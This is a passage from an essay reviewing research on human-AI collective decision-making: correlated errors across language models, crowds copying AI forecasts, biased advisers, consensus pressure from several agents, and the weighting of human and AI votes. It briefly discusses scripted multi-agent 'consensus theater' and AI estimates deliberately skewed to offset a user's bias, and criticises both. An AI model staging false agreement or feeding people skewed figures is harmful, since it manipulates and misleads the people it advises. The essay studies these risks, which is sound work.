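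The test could easily have missed some copying. Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and a minority of people who copied an AI might barely move it. This protects the crowd's forecast much as a majority vote would, but it also means a stable median doesn't show that individuals ignored the AI.

Spiro also asked whether people and language models are biased about the same subjects. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd and the models both overestimated the chance of a "yes" on technology questions by about 25 percentage points, and the correlation between their biases across five subjects was 0.87. On questions that resolved after the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if the crowd were absorbing the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training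 data.

If he is right, a person who ignores the AI may still make the AI's mistake, because both learned from the same sources. That would lower *q* before anyone saw any advice. But the evidence is thin. The technology figures come from 16 questions before the launch and eight after it, so a change in correlation this large could easily arise by chance. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes, so a few surprising results in one subject could make both look biased in the same direction.

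### When an AI makes the choice

People may also let an AI choose for them, not just advise them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether this makes people's choices more alike. In their first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 real users had followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. GPT-4o favoured more popular pages, which made the selections for each user less distinctive. The effect was smaller when GPT-4o had a description of the user, but its choices for each user then covered a narrower range of topics.

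In the second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. An AI with no information about them again chose items that were far more popular than their own picks. An AI personalised with a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations chose items more distinctive than their own.

Participants in the second study chose films from lists that were ordered randomly, by a general AI, or by an AI that tailored the order to them. The order barely affected how distinctive or varied their selections were. Large changes appeared only when the AI chose for them. This suggests that advice that leaves every option open may homogenise people's choices less than delegation does, although a ranked list of films is much weaker advice than a diagnosis.

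Matz and colleagues provide evidence that AI can make behaviour more uniform, but these choices are not errors. Two people who pick the same popular film haven't made a mistake, and ten doctors who come to agree on a diagnosis may all have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. To show that AI makes errors more alike, researchers need questions with correct answers.

### Do different AI products restore variety?

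Using different AI systems helps a group only to the extent that the systems fail on different cases. Suppose a large group splits equally among three AI systems, each of which is wrong 15% of the time, and everyone accepts the answer their system gives. The majority is wrong whenever at least two of the systems are wrong. If the systems err independently, this happens about 6% of the time.

If the three systems give identical answers on a fraction of cases and err independently on the rest, that fraction equals their error correlation. In that case, with a correlation of 0.4, the majority is wrong 9.6% of the time. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that level, the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time, not much better than the 15% for a single system.

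Unexpected outcomes may explain part of that correlation, so the true benefit could be larger, but they don't explain all of it. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still have given an overestimate of about 11 points. The correlation was also no lower (0.78) after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

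Error correlations varied only a little between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 between each of them and Gemini. Three different companies built these models, so the fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that their answers are independent.

Goel and colleagues (2025) used a measure that discounts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did in their multiple-choice tests. An organisation that moves all its staff from a weak system to two leading ones may therefore have fewer AI errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could reach everyone.

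None of these measurements gives a correlation that applies to every task. AI systems can go wrong in different ways on forecasts, exam questions and medical scans, and two models with similar general knowledge may still make different mistakes on a specialised problem. A hospital that wanted to use two systems to check each other would have to compare their mistakes on its own scans.

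## Giving people different aids

If ten doctors share one AI system, they can differ only in how they respond to it, so the group's protection from its errors comes from doctors who keep their own judgment. A hospital could instead give them different systems. Every doctor could then accept the advice she gets and the vote may still be right, as long as the systems fail on different scans. Leading AI models often fail together, which limits this protection.

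The number of people using each system also matters. If a group is split equally among three systems, the people using two correct systems can outvote those using a wrong one. But if 60% of the group accepts the same system's advice, the majority vote repeats that system's answer.

An average doesn't change so abruptly. When the four people who guessed 80, 95, 110 and 135 all moved halfway towards an AI estimate of 120, their average ended up 12.5 above the true value of 100. Now suppose a second AI estimates 80, and each person hears from only one of the two.

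| Advice, in order of guess | Final estimates | Mean individual squared error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | 100, 107.5, 115, 127.5 | 259.4 | 12.5 |
| 120, 120, 80, 80 | 100, 107.5, 95, 107.5 | 34.4 | 2.5 |
| 80, 80, 120, 120 | 80, 87.5, 115, 127.5 | 384.4 | 2.5 |
| 120, 120, 120, 80 | 100, 107.5, 115, 107.5 | 84.4 | 7.5 |

In the second row, each person gets the AI that errs in the opposite direction to their own guess. In the third, each gets the AI that errs in the same direction. Opposite pairing makes individuals far more accurate but does not improve their average, because everyone gives the advice the same weight and the two AIs' errors cancel either way. It is therefore useful when people act on their own answers, but an organisation that needed only the average could assign the AIs at random in equal numbers, without knowing who tends to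 guess high.

The last row shows a risk of letting people choose. Three of the four pick the same AI, and much of its error returns.

### Choice against random assignment

In two experiments, Atwell and Twyman compared choosing decision aids with assigning them at random. The aids were charts, texts and pictures, not modern AI advisers. The aid closest to an AI forecast was a chart from a simple statistical model.

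In the first experiment, 947 people estimated US inflation for November 2021 just before the official figure came out. The three aids were the statistical forecast, which showed about 7%, a short summary of the economy from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), and recent trends in food, energy and other prices. Some participants got one aid at random, some chose one based on a brief description, some could open as many as they liked, and a control group saw none.

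In the second experiment, 1,198 people used an aid to estimate the number of sweets in a bowl from a photograph, and another 100 did so without one. One aid gave the volume of the bowl and of an average sweet. Another showed a larger bowl that held 834 sweets, and the third put a ruler and a single sweet beside the bowl.

| Task and condition | Group's average | Squared error of the average | Mean individual squared error | Variance |
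|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (true value 6.8%): no aid | 5.1% | 2.75 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Random aid | 8.7% | 3.47 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| One chosen aid | 8.0% | 1.38 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| One or more chosen aids | 7.8% | 1.01 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Sweets (true value 488): no aid | 313 | 30,685 | 71,537 | 40,852 |
| Random aid | 430 | 3,422 | 64,316 | 60,894 |
| One chosen aid | 527 | 1,508 | 54,309 | 52,801 |
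| One or more chosen aids | 536 | 2,293 | 65,559 | 63,266 |

Letting people choose their aids worked better than assigning aids at random in all four comparisons, an advantage that Atwell and Twyman call "metawisdom of the crowd". When people chose one aid, the squared error of the average estimate fell by 60% for inflation and 56% for the sweets.

The statistical evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. In the inflation task, the gain from one chosen aid was 0.69 percentage points, only about 1.6 times its standard error. In the sweets task, Atwell and Twyman report a highly significant difference between the two averages, but these lie on opposite sides of the truth, so the test doesn't show that one is closer to it. The distance from the truth shrank by about 20 sweets, with a standard error of about 17. Each experiment also had only one main question, so neither shows how often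 choice would help over many questions.

Atwell and Twyman attribute the gain to the diverse errors people make when they use diverse aids, not to the popularity of the best aid. They are right that the best aid wasn't popular. In the inflation task, people with the Federal Reserve summary came closest to the truth, but only 51 of the 290 people who chose one aid picked it, while 76 picked the price trends, the worst aid. The claim about diversity is harder to reconcile with the table. In three of the four comparisons, the variance was lower under choice than under random assignment, and the group improved because individual errors fell by more than the variance did.

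The two tasks also improved for different reasons. In the inflation task, the mix of aids people chose didn't help. If the people who chose each aid had done only as well as those who got it at random, the average would have been 8.68%, no better than the 8.66% under random assignment. But people who chose the forecast chart averaged 7.5%, while those who got it at random averaged 8.1%. Perhaps people picked aids they knew how to use.

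In the sweets task, only 11% of people chose the worst aid, the ruler, which a third of the participants got under random assignment. However, people who chose the volumes overestimated much more than those who got them at random, with an average estimate of 578 against 510. The 44 people who chose the ruler guessed far too low, which offset some of this overestimation. Atwell and Twyman calculate that the average would have risen from 527 to 552 if those 44 had used the other two aids. This is the clearest support for their point about diverse errors, since removing the least accurate aid would have made the group less accurate.

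Giving everyone the best aid would still have been more accurate than letting people choose. The people who got the Federal Reserve summary at random were off by 0.2 percentage points on average, and those who got the larger bowl were off by 17 sweets. An organisation that knows which aid is best has little reason to offer the others. Choice is more attractive when nobody knows which aid is best, but an unlucky set of aids can be worse than none. In the inflation task, the group with random aids was slightly further from the truth than the group without any.

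### Advisers that lean the other way

Instead of letting people choose, an organisation could give each person an AI whose errors oppose hers. If *h* is the error of her own estimate and *w* is the weight she gives the AI, the errors cancel when the AI's error is:

a = −h × (1 − w) / w

Someone whose estimate is 10 too high and who moves halfway towards the AI's estimate will reach the right answer only if the AI is 10 too low. If she moves only a fifth of the way, the AI has to be 40 too low. An accurate AI would leave her 5 too high in the first case and 8 too high in the second.

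Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025), in *Effective but untrustworthy*, found the same pattern in simulations and then tested it on 512 people in Japan. Participants saw grids of dark and light tiles that stood for a patient's cells, and had to call a grid "positive" if more than half the tiles were dark. They judged 82 grids alone, then 82 with a fictional AI's verdict, then 82 alone again. Most leaned towards "positive", and on average they switched from "negative" to "positive" somewhat below the correct point of 50% dark tiles.

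The researchers randomly gave each person one of five AIs, which differed only in their switching points. They focused on hard grids, which were between 43% and 53% dark. The third column of the table follows from the AIs' switching points, assuming a grid that is exactly half dark counts as negative.

| AI | Its switching point | AI right on hard grids | People right on hard grids | People's switching point |
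|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 100% | 75.7% | 48.0% |
| Moderate opposite bias | 55% | 73% | 73.8% | 49.4% |
| Strong opposite bias | 60% | 73% | 70.2% | 49.2% |
| Moderate bias in people's direction | 45% | 55% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Strong bias in people's direction | 40% | 27% | 51.3% | 44.3% |

The AI with a moderate opposite bias did almost as well as the accurate AI. It corrected people's lean more than the accurate AI did, bringing their switching point nearer to 50%, but it also gave them wrong answers on some grids.

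The choice of hard grids favoured AIs that leaned towards "negative", because most grids between 43% and 53% dark are negative. Some of the gap between 73.8% and 61.5% therefore comes from these AIs giving more accurate advice than those that leaned towards "positive", whatever the person's own bias. The experiment also didn't match AIs to individuals. The AIs that leaned towards "negative" opposed most participants' bias only because most participants leaned towards "positive".

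The accurate AI was always right, yet people who saw its verdicts still got about a quarter of the hard grids wrong. An opposite bias looks competitive with the accurate AI here largely because people ignored so much correct advice. In the final round without AI, those who had seen the moderate opposite bias scored slightly higher than those who had seen the accurate AI (72.3% against 70.7%). This difference appeared immediately after the AI round and may not last.

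After the AI round, participants rated how much they trusted the AI. Those who leaned most towards "positive" at the start gave higher ratings to AIs with the same lean (correlations of about 0.43 and 0.51) and lower ratings to AIs that leaned the other way (0.46 and 0.41). People probably judged the AI by how often it agreed with them, since nobody told them the right answers. If so, an AI that could correct a person's errors would often seem wrong to that person.

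### Advisers that make unfamiliar mistakes

People also preferred AI errors like their own in a study that did tell them the right answers for a while. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, first had 305 people answer questions without advice, to find out which questions people usually get wrong. The questions were whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. The researchers then built equally accurate machine advisers that were either "similar", failing on questions that most people got wrong, or "dissimilar", failing on questions that most people got right.

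Another 596 people answered 50 questions with one of these advisers or with one whose errors were random. They saw the correct answers for the first 25 but still rated the similar advisers as more accurate than the dissimilar ones. When an adviser contradicted them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was similar and 26% if it was dissimilar.

Dissimilar advisers still changed more answers overall, because they contradicted people about 57% of the time, compared with 26% for similar ones. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, though the difference was barely significant. But that improvement fell further short of what it would have been if people had taken only the correct advice.

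The researchers saw no evidence that either kind of adviser made it easier to tell good advice from bad. But their regression implies that when similar advisers contradicted people, people took 47% of the correct advice and 34% of the wrong advice. When dissimilar advisers contradicted them, they took 36% of the correct advice and 12% of the wrong advice. The wider gap for dissimilar advisers makes sense because they made their mistakes on easy questions, where people had good reason to keep their own answers.

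This pattern could help a group even if everyone has the same adviser. Suppose 40% of a large group would get a hard question right alone. If a dissimilar adviser gets it right and 36% of those who were wrong switch to its answer, about 62% of the group ends up right. If a similar adviser gets it wrong and 34% of those who were right follow it, only about 26% of the group stays right. Now suppose 90% would get an easy question right alone. If the dissimilar adviser gets it wrong and misleads 12% of them, about 79% of the group is still right. With the dissimilar adviser, a majority is therefore right on both questions, whereas without an adviser a majority would be right only on the easy one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues didn't measure group votes, and the rates would vary from question to question.

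### Several AIs for each person

Another approach is to show everyone several AIs at once. *More Isn't Always Better* tested this with 348 people, 260 of whom were in an experiment on panel size. They predicted people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, and then saw advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

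In two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. Accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one for incomes, and 68% and 64% for dating. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task. This may be partly because people gained nothing from the advice when a panel of five split three to two, although they gained in all three tasks when it split four to one.

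Agreement among the AIs made people more likely to follow them, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the income task, people who started with a wrong answer took correct advice 90% of the time from a unanimous panel of three and 46% of the time from a split one. When a unanimous panel was wrong, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three AIs dissented. They kept it 42% and 75% of the time, respectively, in the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% in the dating task.

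Following a unanimous panel more often is reasonable if unanimous panels are right more often. But if a large group all saw the same unanimous, wrong panel, a majority vote would fail at these rates even if every member had started with the right answer. If one AI dissented, the vote would be right if more than 83% of the group had started with the right answer in the income task, 67% in the reoffending task or 77% in the dating task. The rates varied widely between participants, partly because each saw few unanimous mistakes.

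A single dissenter among five AIs also made people less likely to switch, but the drop was clear only for reoffending (from 67% to 38%) and dating (from 65% to 42%). In a separate test with 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not change average accuracy or reliance.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied agreement that carried no independent evidence. They had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy questions with three GPT-4o agents whose positions the researchers had scripted. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two agreed. Confidence also rose faster with three opposing agents than with one. In a third condition, the two supportive agents changed sides one after the other, and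 people ended up more confident than those who had faced one opposing agent throughout.

The experiment measured changes of opinion, not accuracy, so it can't show how many people the agents misled. Some suspicious participants dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" or took repetitive answers as a sign of coordination, and some became more attached to their original views. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which a company stages agreement to steer its users. Unlike a colleague's second opinion, a second agent running on the same model may add only the appearance of support.

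Earlier studies had mixed results on whether machines can put this kind of pressure on people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one experiment in which people didn't conform significantly to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist. The type of task may explain some of the variation, since Lee and Lee found smaller and less consistent effects on policy questions than on factual claims.

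*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) considers an AI that shows separate assessments based on different kinds of evidence instead of one combined verdict. The paper predicts that conflict between the assessments will warn people about flawed advice, but notes that conflict between separate systems can also make people distrust good advice.

### Is it right to bias an adviser on purpose?

To oppose a person's bias, an organisation first has to know what it is. Shirasuna and colleagues acknowledge that this means collecting data on each person beforehand, and that they don't know how much data would be enough. The organisation would also need to know how much weight the person gives the AI, because the right amount of bias depends on that weight. One measurement may not cover all of a person's work, since the radiologists who read chest X-rays were far more accurate on some kinds of case than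 on others.

A bias in the wrong direction greatly reduces accuracy. On the hard grids, people were right 73.8% of the time with a moderate bias that opposed the usual lean and 61.5% of the time with a moderate bias in the same direction as that lean. Both figures are below the 75.7% for the accurate AI, so on this evidence a deliberate bias wouldn't improve accuracy even if the organisation always chose the right direction.

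Skewing an AI's estimates to offset a person's bias would also mislead the person it was meant to help. A doctor who receives an artificially low estimate of cancer risk may repeat it to a patient or use it in a later decision where her own bias no longer offsets it. If she discovers the practice, she may give the AI's estimates less weight, and the correction will stop working. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues add that knowing which errors people tolerate could help someone make a poor adviser more persuasive.

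An organisation that knows a person's bias well enough to design an AI to offset it could instead tell her about the bias, or adjust her estimates after she gives them. She may not correct the bias even when told about it, and the organisation can't adjust her estimates if she makes the final decision herself. But neither option requires giving her false information.

Matching is easier to defend when the organisation chooses among AI systems that all aim to be accurate. Developers can often build several models with similar accuracy but different errors, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest choosing among them by comparing their errors with people's. A hospital could then assign a doctor the model that does best on the cases she most often gets wrong. The hospital might have to choose for her, because the trust ratings suggest she would prefer a model that shares her mistakes.

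## Combining human and AI judgments made separately

Even a well-chosen AI adviser can mislead people who see its answer before settling on their own. An organisation can avoid this by collecting people's answers before they see the AI's, then combining them all. The result is a *hybrid group*, whose answer draws on both human and AI judgments. A wrong AI answer can't sway the people in the group, but the rule for combining answers may still select it.

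### Why people answer first

If nine of ten doctors agree with an AI after seeing its answer, the hospital doesn't know how many would have reached that answer alone. If the doctors answered first, the hospital knows that all nine did. It can also decide how much weight to give the AI's answer, rather than leaving that to each doctor's habits.

Those habits can keep people from benefiting from a good AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

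Bad advice can still do harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

Collecting people's answers before they see the AI's also prevents the group from counting the AI's opinion many times. When the four people who guessed 80, 95, 110 and 135 all moved halfway towards an AI estimate of 120, their average was 12.5 too high. If they keep their own guesses and the AI's estimate is included as a fifth, the AI has a fifth of the total weight instead of half, and the average is 108, which is 8 too high. The group would still have done better without this AI, since the average of the four original guesses was only 5 too high.

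On average, a group can do better with the AI than without it. Suppose again that *n* people make independent errors with variance σ², and that the AI's error is independent of theirs and has variance σ²/k. The most accurate weighted average gives each person a weight of 1/(n + k) and the AI a weight of k/(n + k). Its expected squared error is:

σ² / (n + k)

With ten people and an AI as accurate as one of them (k = 1), this comes to 0.091σ², compared with the earlier figures of 0.1σ² without the AI and 0.275σ² with AI advice.

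An organisation rarely knows *k*, but it can do reasonably well by counting the AI as one more person. The average then improves as long as the AI's expected squared error is less than (2 + 1/n) times a person's. So an AI that is somewhat worse than the people can still help them if it makes different mistakes.

If the AI's answer is hidden, it can't alert a doctor to a tumour that she has overlooked but might recognise at once if it were pointed out. Their separate answers show only that she and the AI disagree. A hospital could show her the AI's output after recording her answer, but if she could then change that answer, the result would again depend on how well she uses advice.

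### How much the AI's answer should count

In a vote, an accurate AI should count for more than one person. If all voters are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An AI that is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions gets a weight of 1.73, and a person who is right on 70% gets 0.85, so the AI's answer counts as about two people's votes. The table applies this weighting to the AI and the people from the earlier voting example, in which each advised person adopted the AI's answer 70% of the time.

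| Group and method | Right overall | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, no AI | 83.7% | 84% |
| 5 people, AI advice | 85.4% | 7% |
| 5 people answering first, AI has two votes | 90.3% | 53% |
| 11 people, no AI | 92.2% | 92% |
| 11 people, AI advice | 85.2% | 1% |
| 11 people answering first, AI has two votes | 95.0% | 79% |

Separate answers give the best overall accuracy for both group sizes and restore much, but not all, of the group's ability to outvote a wrong AI. The AI has two votes, so when it is wrong, four of the five people must be right instead of three.

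These weights assume that the organisation knows how accurate everyone is and that nobody's errors overlap. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested what happens when the organisation has to learn the weights from past answers. They used an earlier experiment where people judged whether news headlines were genuine. Half of the headlines were genuine. In the other half, the experimenters had swapped two groups, so that a headline about men being better off than women became one about women being better off than men. Abels and Lenaerts gave the same task to 18 language models and formed groups of eight from the recorded answers.

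Individually, people were right 55% of the time and the models 61%. The table shows the accuracy of the groups under three rules for combining judgments. The first is a simple average. The second gives each member a fixed weight learned from other headlines. The third can give each member different weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. The "top models" scored highest on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

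| Group of eight | Simple average | Fixed learned weights | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Randomly chosen models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and randomly chosen models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Top models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and top models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

With simple averaging, groups of people and randomly chosen models did slightly worse than groups of models alone. The most accurate single model, GPT-4o, was right 72.1% of the time, more often than any group in the first column. An organisation that already knew which model was best would have done better using it alone than averaging it with others.

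With weights learned for each topic instead of a simple average, the best mixed group reached 81.3%, nine points above GPT-4o. People gained the most from this rule, rising from 61% to 75%, because different people were reliable on different topics. A simple average ignores these differences because it gives each person the same weight on every headline.

The models gained less because they tended to fail on the same headlines. Abels and Lenaerts measured this overlap with Yule's Q. For two judges, let *a* be the number of headlines both get right, *d* the number both get wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Then:

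Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when one of them errs only when the other does. Its average was 0.855 among the models, 0.387 among the people and 0.548 in mixed groups. Q is usually larger than an ordinary correlation between errors, and at these levels of accuracy the three averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.55, 0.2 and 0.3. Under Zou and colleagues' formula, eight members whose errors correlate at 0.55 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent members, and eight whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.3.

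Averaging can also make a shared bias clearer. Only a minority of the models were significantly biased on altered headlines about gender, but the models' average was, because averaging removed their individual errors and left the bias they shared. Weighting judgments by topic reduced the number of significant biases in groups of models. In groups that included people, it reduced the biases until none was statistically significant.

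To learn such weights, an organisation needs many past cases with known answers and a record of how each person judged them. A news organisation might have these for its fact-checkers, but a hospital often won't if its doctors change frequently and a missed tumour may take years to appear. The headline task was also so hard that the average person did barely better than chance, which left unusual room for improvement.

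### What doctors knew that the models missed

Doctors usually have to choose a diagnosis from thousands of diseases rather than answer yes or no. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined human and AI answers to this kind of question. They used 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians ranging from trainees to senior doctors had provided 40,762 diagnoses, each a single disease or a ranked list. The researchers asked five language models from 2023 and early 2024 to rank their five most likely diagnoses: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large.

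Software first matched differently worded diagnoses to a standard list of medical terms. The researchers then gave one point to each doctor's or model's first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. They multiplied these points by the weight assigned to that doctor or model, added them up for each disease, and ranked the diseases by their totals.

This rule can put a diagnosis first even if neither the model nor any doctor did. Suppose a model and two doctors each rank a different wrong disease first and the correct one second. With equal weights, the correct disease gets 1.5 points and each of the wrong ones gets 1. If the model's weight is *w* and each doctor's is 1, the model's wrong first choice gets *w* points and the correct disease gets 1 + *w*/2. The correct disease therefore wins as long as the model has less weight than the two doctors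 combined. If the model has more, its wrong first choice wins.

The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Every member started with a weight of 1. When the researchers scored answers simply as right or wrong, a member who got a training case right gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong, so members gained more for being right when more of the others were wrong. In a group of five, the only member with the right answer gained 0.8, while four members who were all right gained 0.2 each. But many doctors had diagnosed only a few cases, so all doctors had to share one weight, and the rule couldn't identify those who were best at correcting the models.

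Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but adding one physician's answer still improved every model. Adding a model also improved groups of several physicians. This is *complementarity*, in which a human-AI combination does better than either alone.

This was possible because the physicians listed some correct diagnoses that the models missed. The models omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time and ranked it first 20% to 26% of the time, while a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time.

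These rescue rates are values of *q* for open-ended questions, and they are well below the doctors' usual performance. Across all cases, an individual doctor listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time, and a group of five 78%. Doctors and models therefore tended to find the same cases hard.

The overlap in misses can be calculated from the published percentages. The model with the fewest misses left out the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual physician did so in 49%. If their misses had been independent, both would have failed on about 17% of cases. They actually both failed on about 24%, which implies an error correlation of about 0.3. At least one of their two lists included the correct diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model's list alone.

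A correct diagnosis on one list won't always come first in the combined ranking, but it often did because the wrong answers were scattered over many diseases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same disease first than two wrong models were. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage because they have only one wrong answer.

Zöller and colleagues consider the improvement they found an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many routine ones. The doctors also worked from text and could not examine a patient, and the groups were only combinations of recorded answers.

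Newer models may miss fewer diagnoses, so the percentages could be quite different today. The best of the five models gained the least from an added physician, which suggests that the benefit shrinks as models improve. But a better model could still miss some diagnoses that doctors easily catch, and only testing both on the same cases can show how many. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has a suitable design, with physicians and four newer models (ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) working on the same 40 cases. It isn't a replication, though, and if a model missed a quarter of those cases, researchers would have only ten misses to use in estimating how often doctors could correct it.

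### Letting a second person break the tie

Unlike learned weights, the tiebreaker method, which Berger and his colleagues call the *hybrid confirmation tree*, requires no past data. A person and an AI answer a two-option question separately. A second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides only if the first two disagree.

The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person has to work only when her vote could matter. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, the method's accuracy is:

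hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, the terms are 59.5%, 7.35% and 17.85%, so the method is right 84.7% of the time. It needs an average of 1.36 people per case. A majority vote among three people would be right 78.4% of the time. It would need an average of 2.42 people per case, even if the third person judged only the cases where the first two disagreed.

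The method is slightly less accurate here than the AI alone. It overrules the AI only when both people contradict it, so it beats the AI only if two such people are more likely to be right than the AI is:

h²(1 − m) > (1 − h)²m

If people are right 70% of the time, the method beats the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is below 84.5%, and beats a vote among three people only when the AI's accuracy is above 70%. This range shrinks if people tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that they are right.

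Real data followed the same pattern. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applied the method to six sets of recorded answers about skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people, used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, and outperformed votes among 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six sets. In five of the sets, people's answers resembled one another's more than they resembled the AI's, so two people who contradicted the AI were often making the same mistake.

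An organisation may still prefer the method to the AI alone because laws such as the European AI Act require human oversight in high-stakes decisions, and with the method at least one person always approves the final answer. Where these laws apply, the realistic alternative to the method may be a person who decides after seeing the AI's advice.

*Beyond AI advice* makes that comparison using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets. The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten, by margins ranging from 0.3 percentage points for judging beer reviews to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. The pooled estimate of its advantage is 4.45 points, higher than the simple average of about 3.4, probably because predictions of rearrest make up 62% of the cases and showed an advantage of 5.8 points.

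The tiebreaker method usually still did better when the advised person was given an explanation of the AI's answer. It was credibly better in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about as good in two, and worse in three. Those three all involved the fake hotel reviews, where people without AI help did barely better than chance, so a second person's answer was of little use.

The method improves on advice because of how it resolves disagreements. The table compares the rates given earlier. In it, the advised person is someone whose first answer contradicted the AI's.

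| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The advised person | 34% | 80% |
| A second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer | 71% | 47% |

The second person had no earlier answer to defend, so she was twice as likely as the advised person to agree with the AI when it was right. But she hadn't shown that she could solve the case, whereas an advised person who received wrong advice had already solved it.

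The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI advice, since the tiebreaker method uses more human work. The share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 20% (experts identifying growths in the bowel) to 49% (hotel reviews). A hospital with enough staff for this might also get better results from AI advice by giving the advised doctor a colleague to consult. Where two people already judge every case, as European guidelines recommend for mammograms, the method could save work instead.

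The method's accuracy depended on who broke ties in the five datasets where Berger and colleagues could sort people by unaided accuracy. When a person from the bottom third answered first and one from the top third broke ties, the method was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it was about a point less accurate. Since the second person sees only a minority of cases, an organisation could reserve its most accurate people for that role.

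The researchers simulated tiebreaks in all ten datasets by pairing answers that people had given on their own, without knowing that anyone disagreed. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess what the AI had answered. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer how often people took the AI's advice by comparing separate groups with and without that advice. The advantage in overall accuracy is consistent across very different tasks, but it is a prediction of how such groups would perform.

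### When the AI is wrong

Despite its overall advantage, the tiebreaker method was much less accurate than people when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than unaided people. When the AI was right, the method was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people and 15.9 points more accurate than unaided people.

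The rule itself causes the loss compared with unaided people, because when the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are. Suppose the AI misses a tumour that each doctor has an independent 70% chance of spotting. If the first doctor also misses it, she agrees with the AI and no second doctor checks. If she spots it, she disagrees with the AI, and the decision passes to a second doctor, who may miss it. The method therefore finds the tumour 49% of the time, compared with 70% for a single doctor working without the AI.

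Whether the method also does worse than AI advice depends on how often people keep their own answers when the AI disagrees. An advised doctor who has found the tumour helps the patient only if she keeps to her finding after seeing the AI's answer. People in the ten datasets usually kept their own answers. In a workplace where people give in to the AI more easily, separate answers could protect better than advice does. In the earlier voting example, where people adopt the AI's answer 70% of the time, an advised person is right on only 21% of the AI's errors, compared with 49% for the tiebreaker method.

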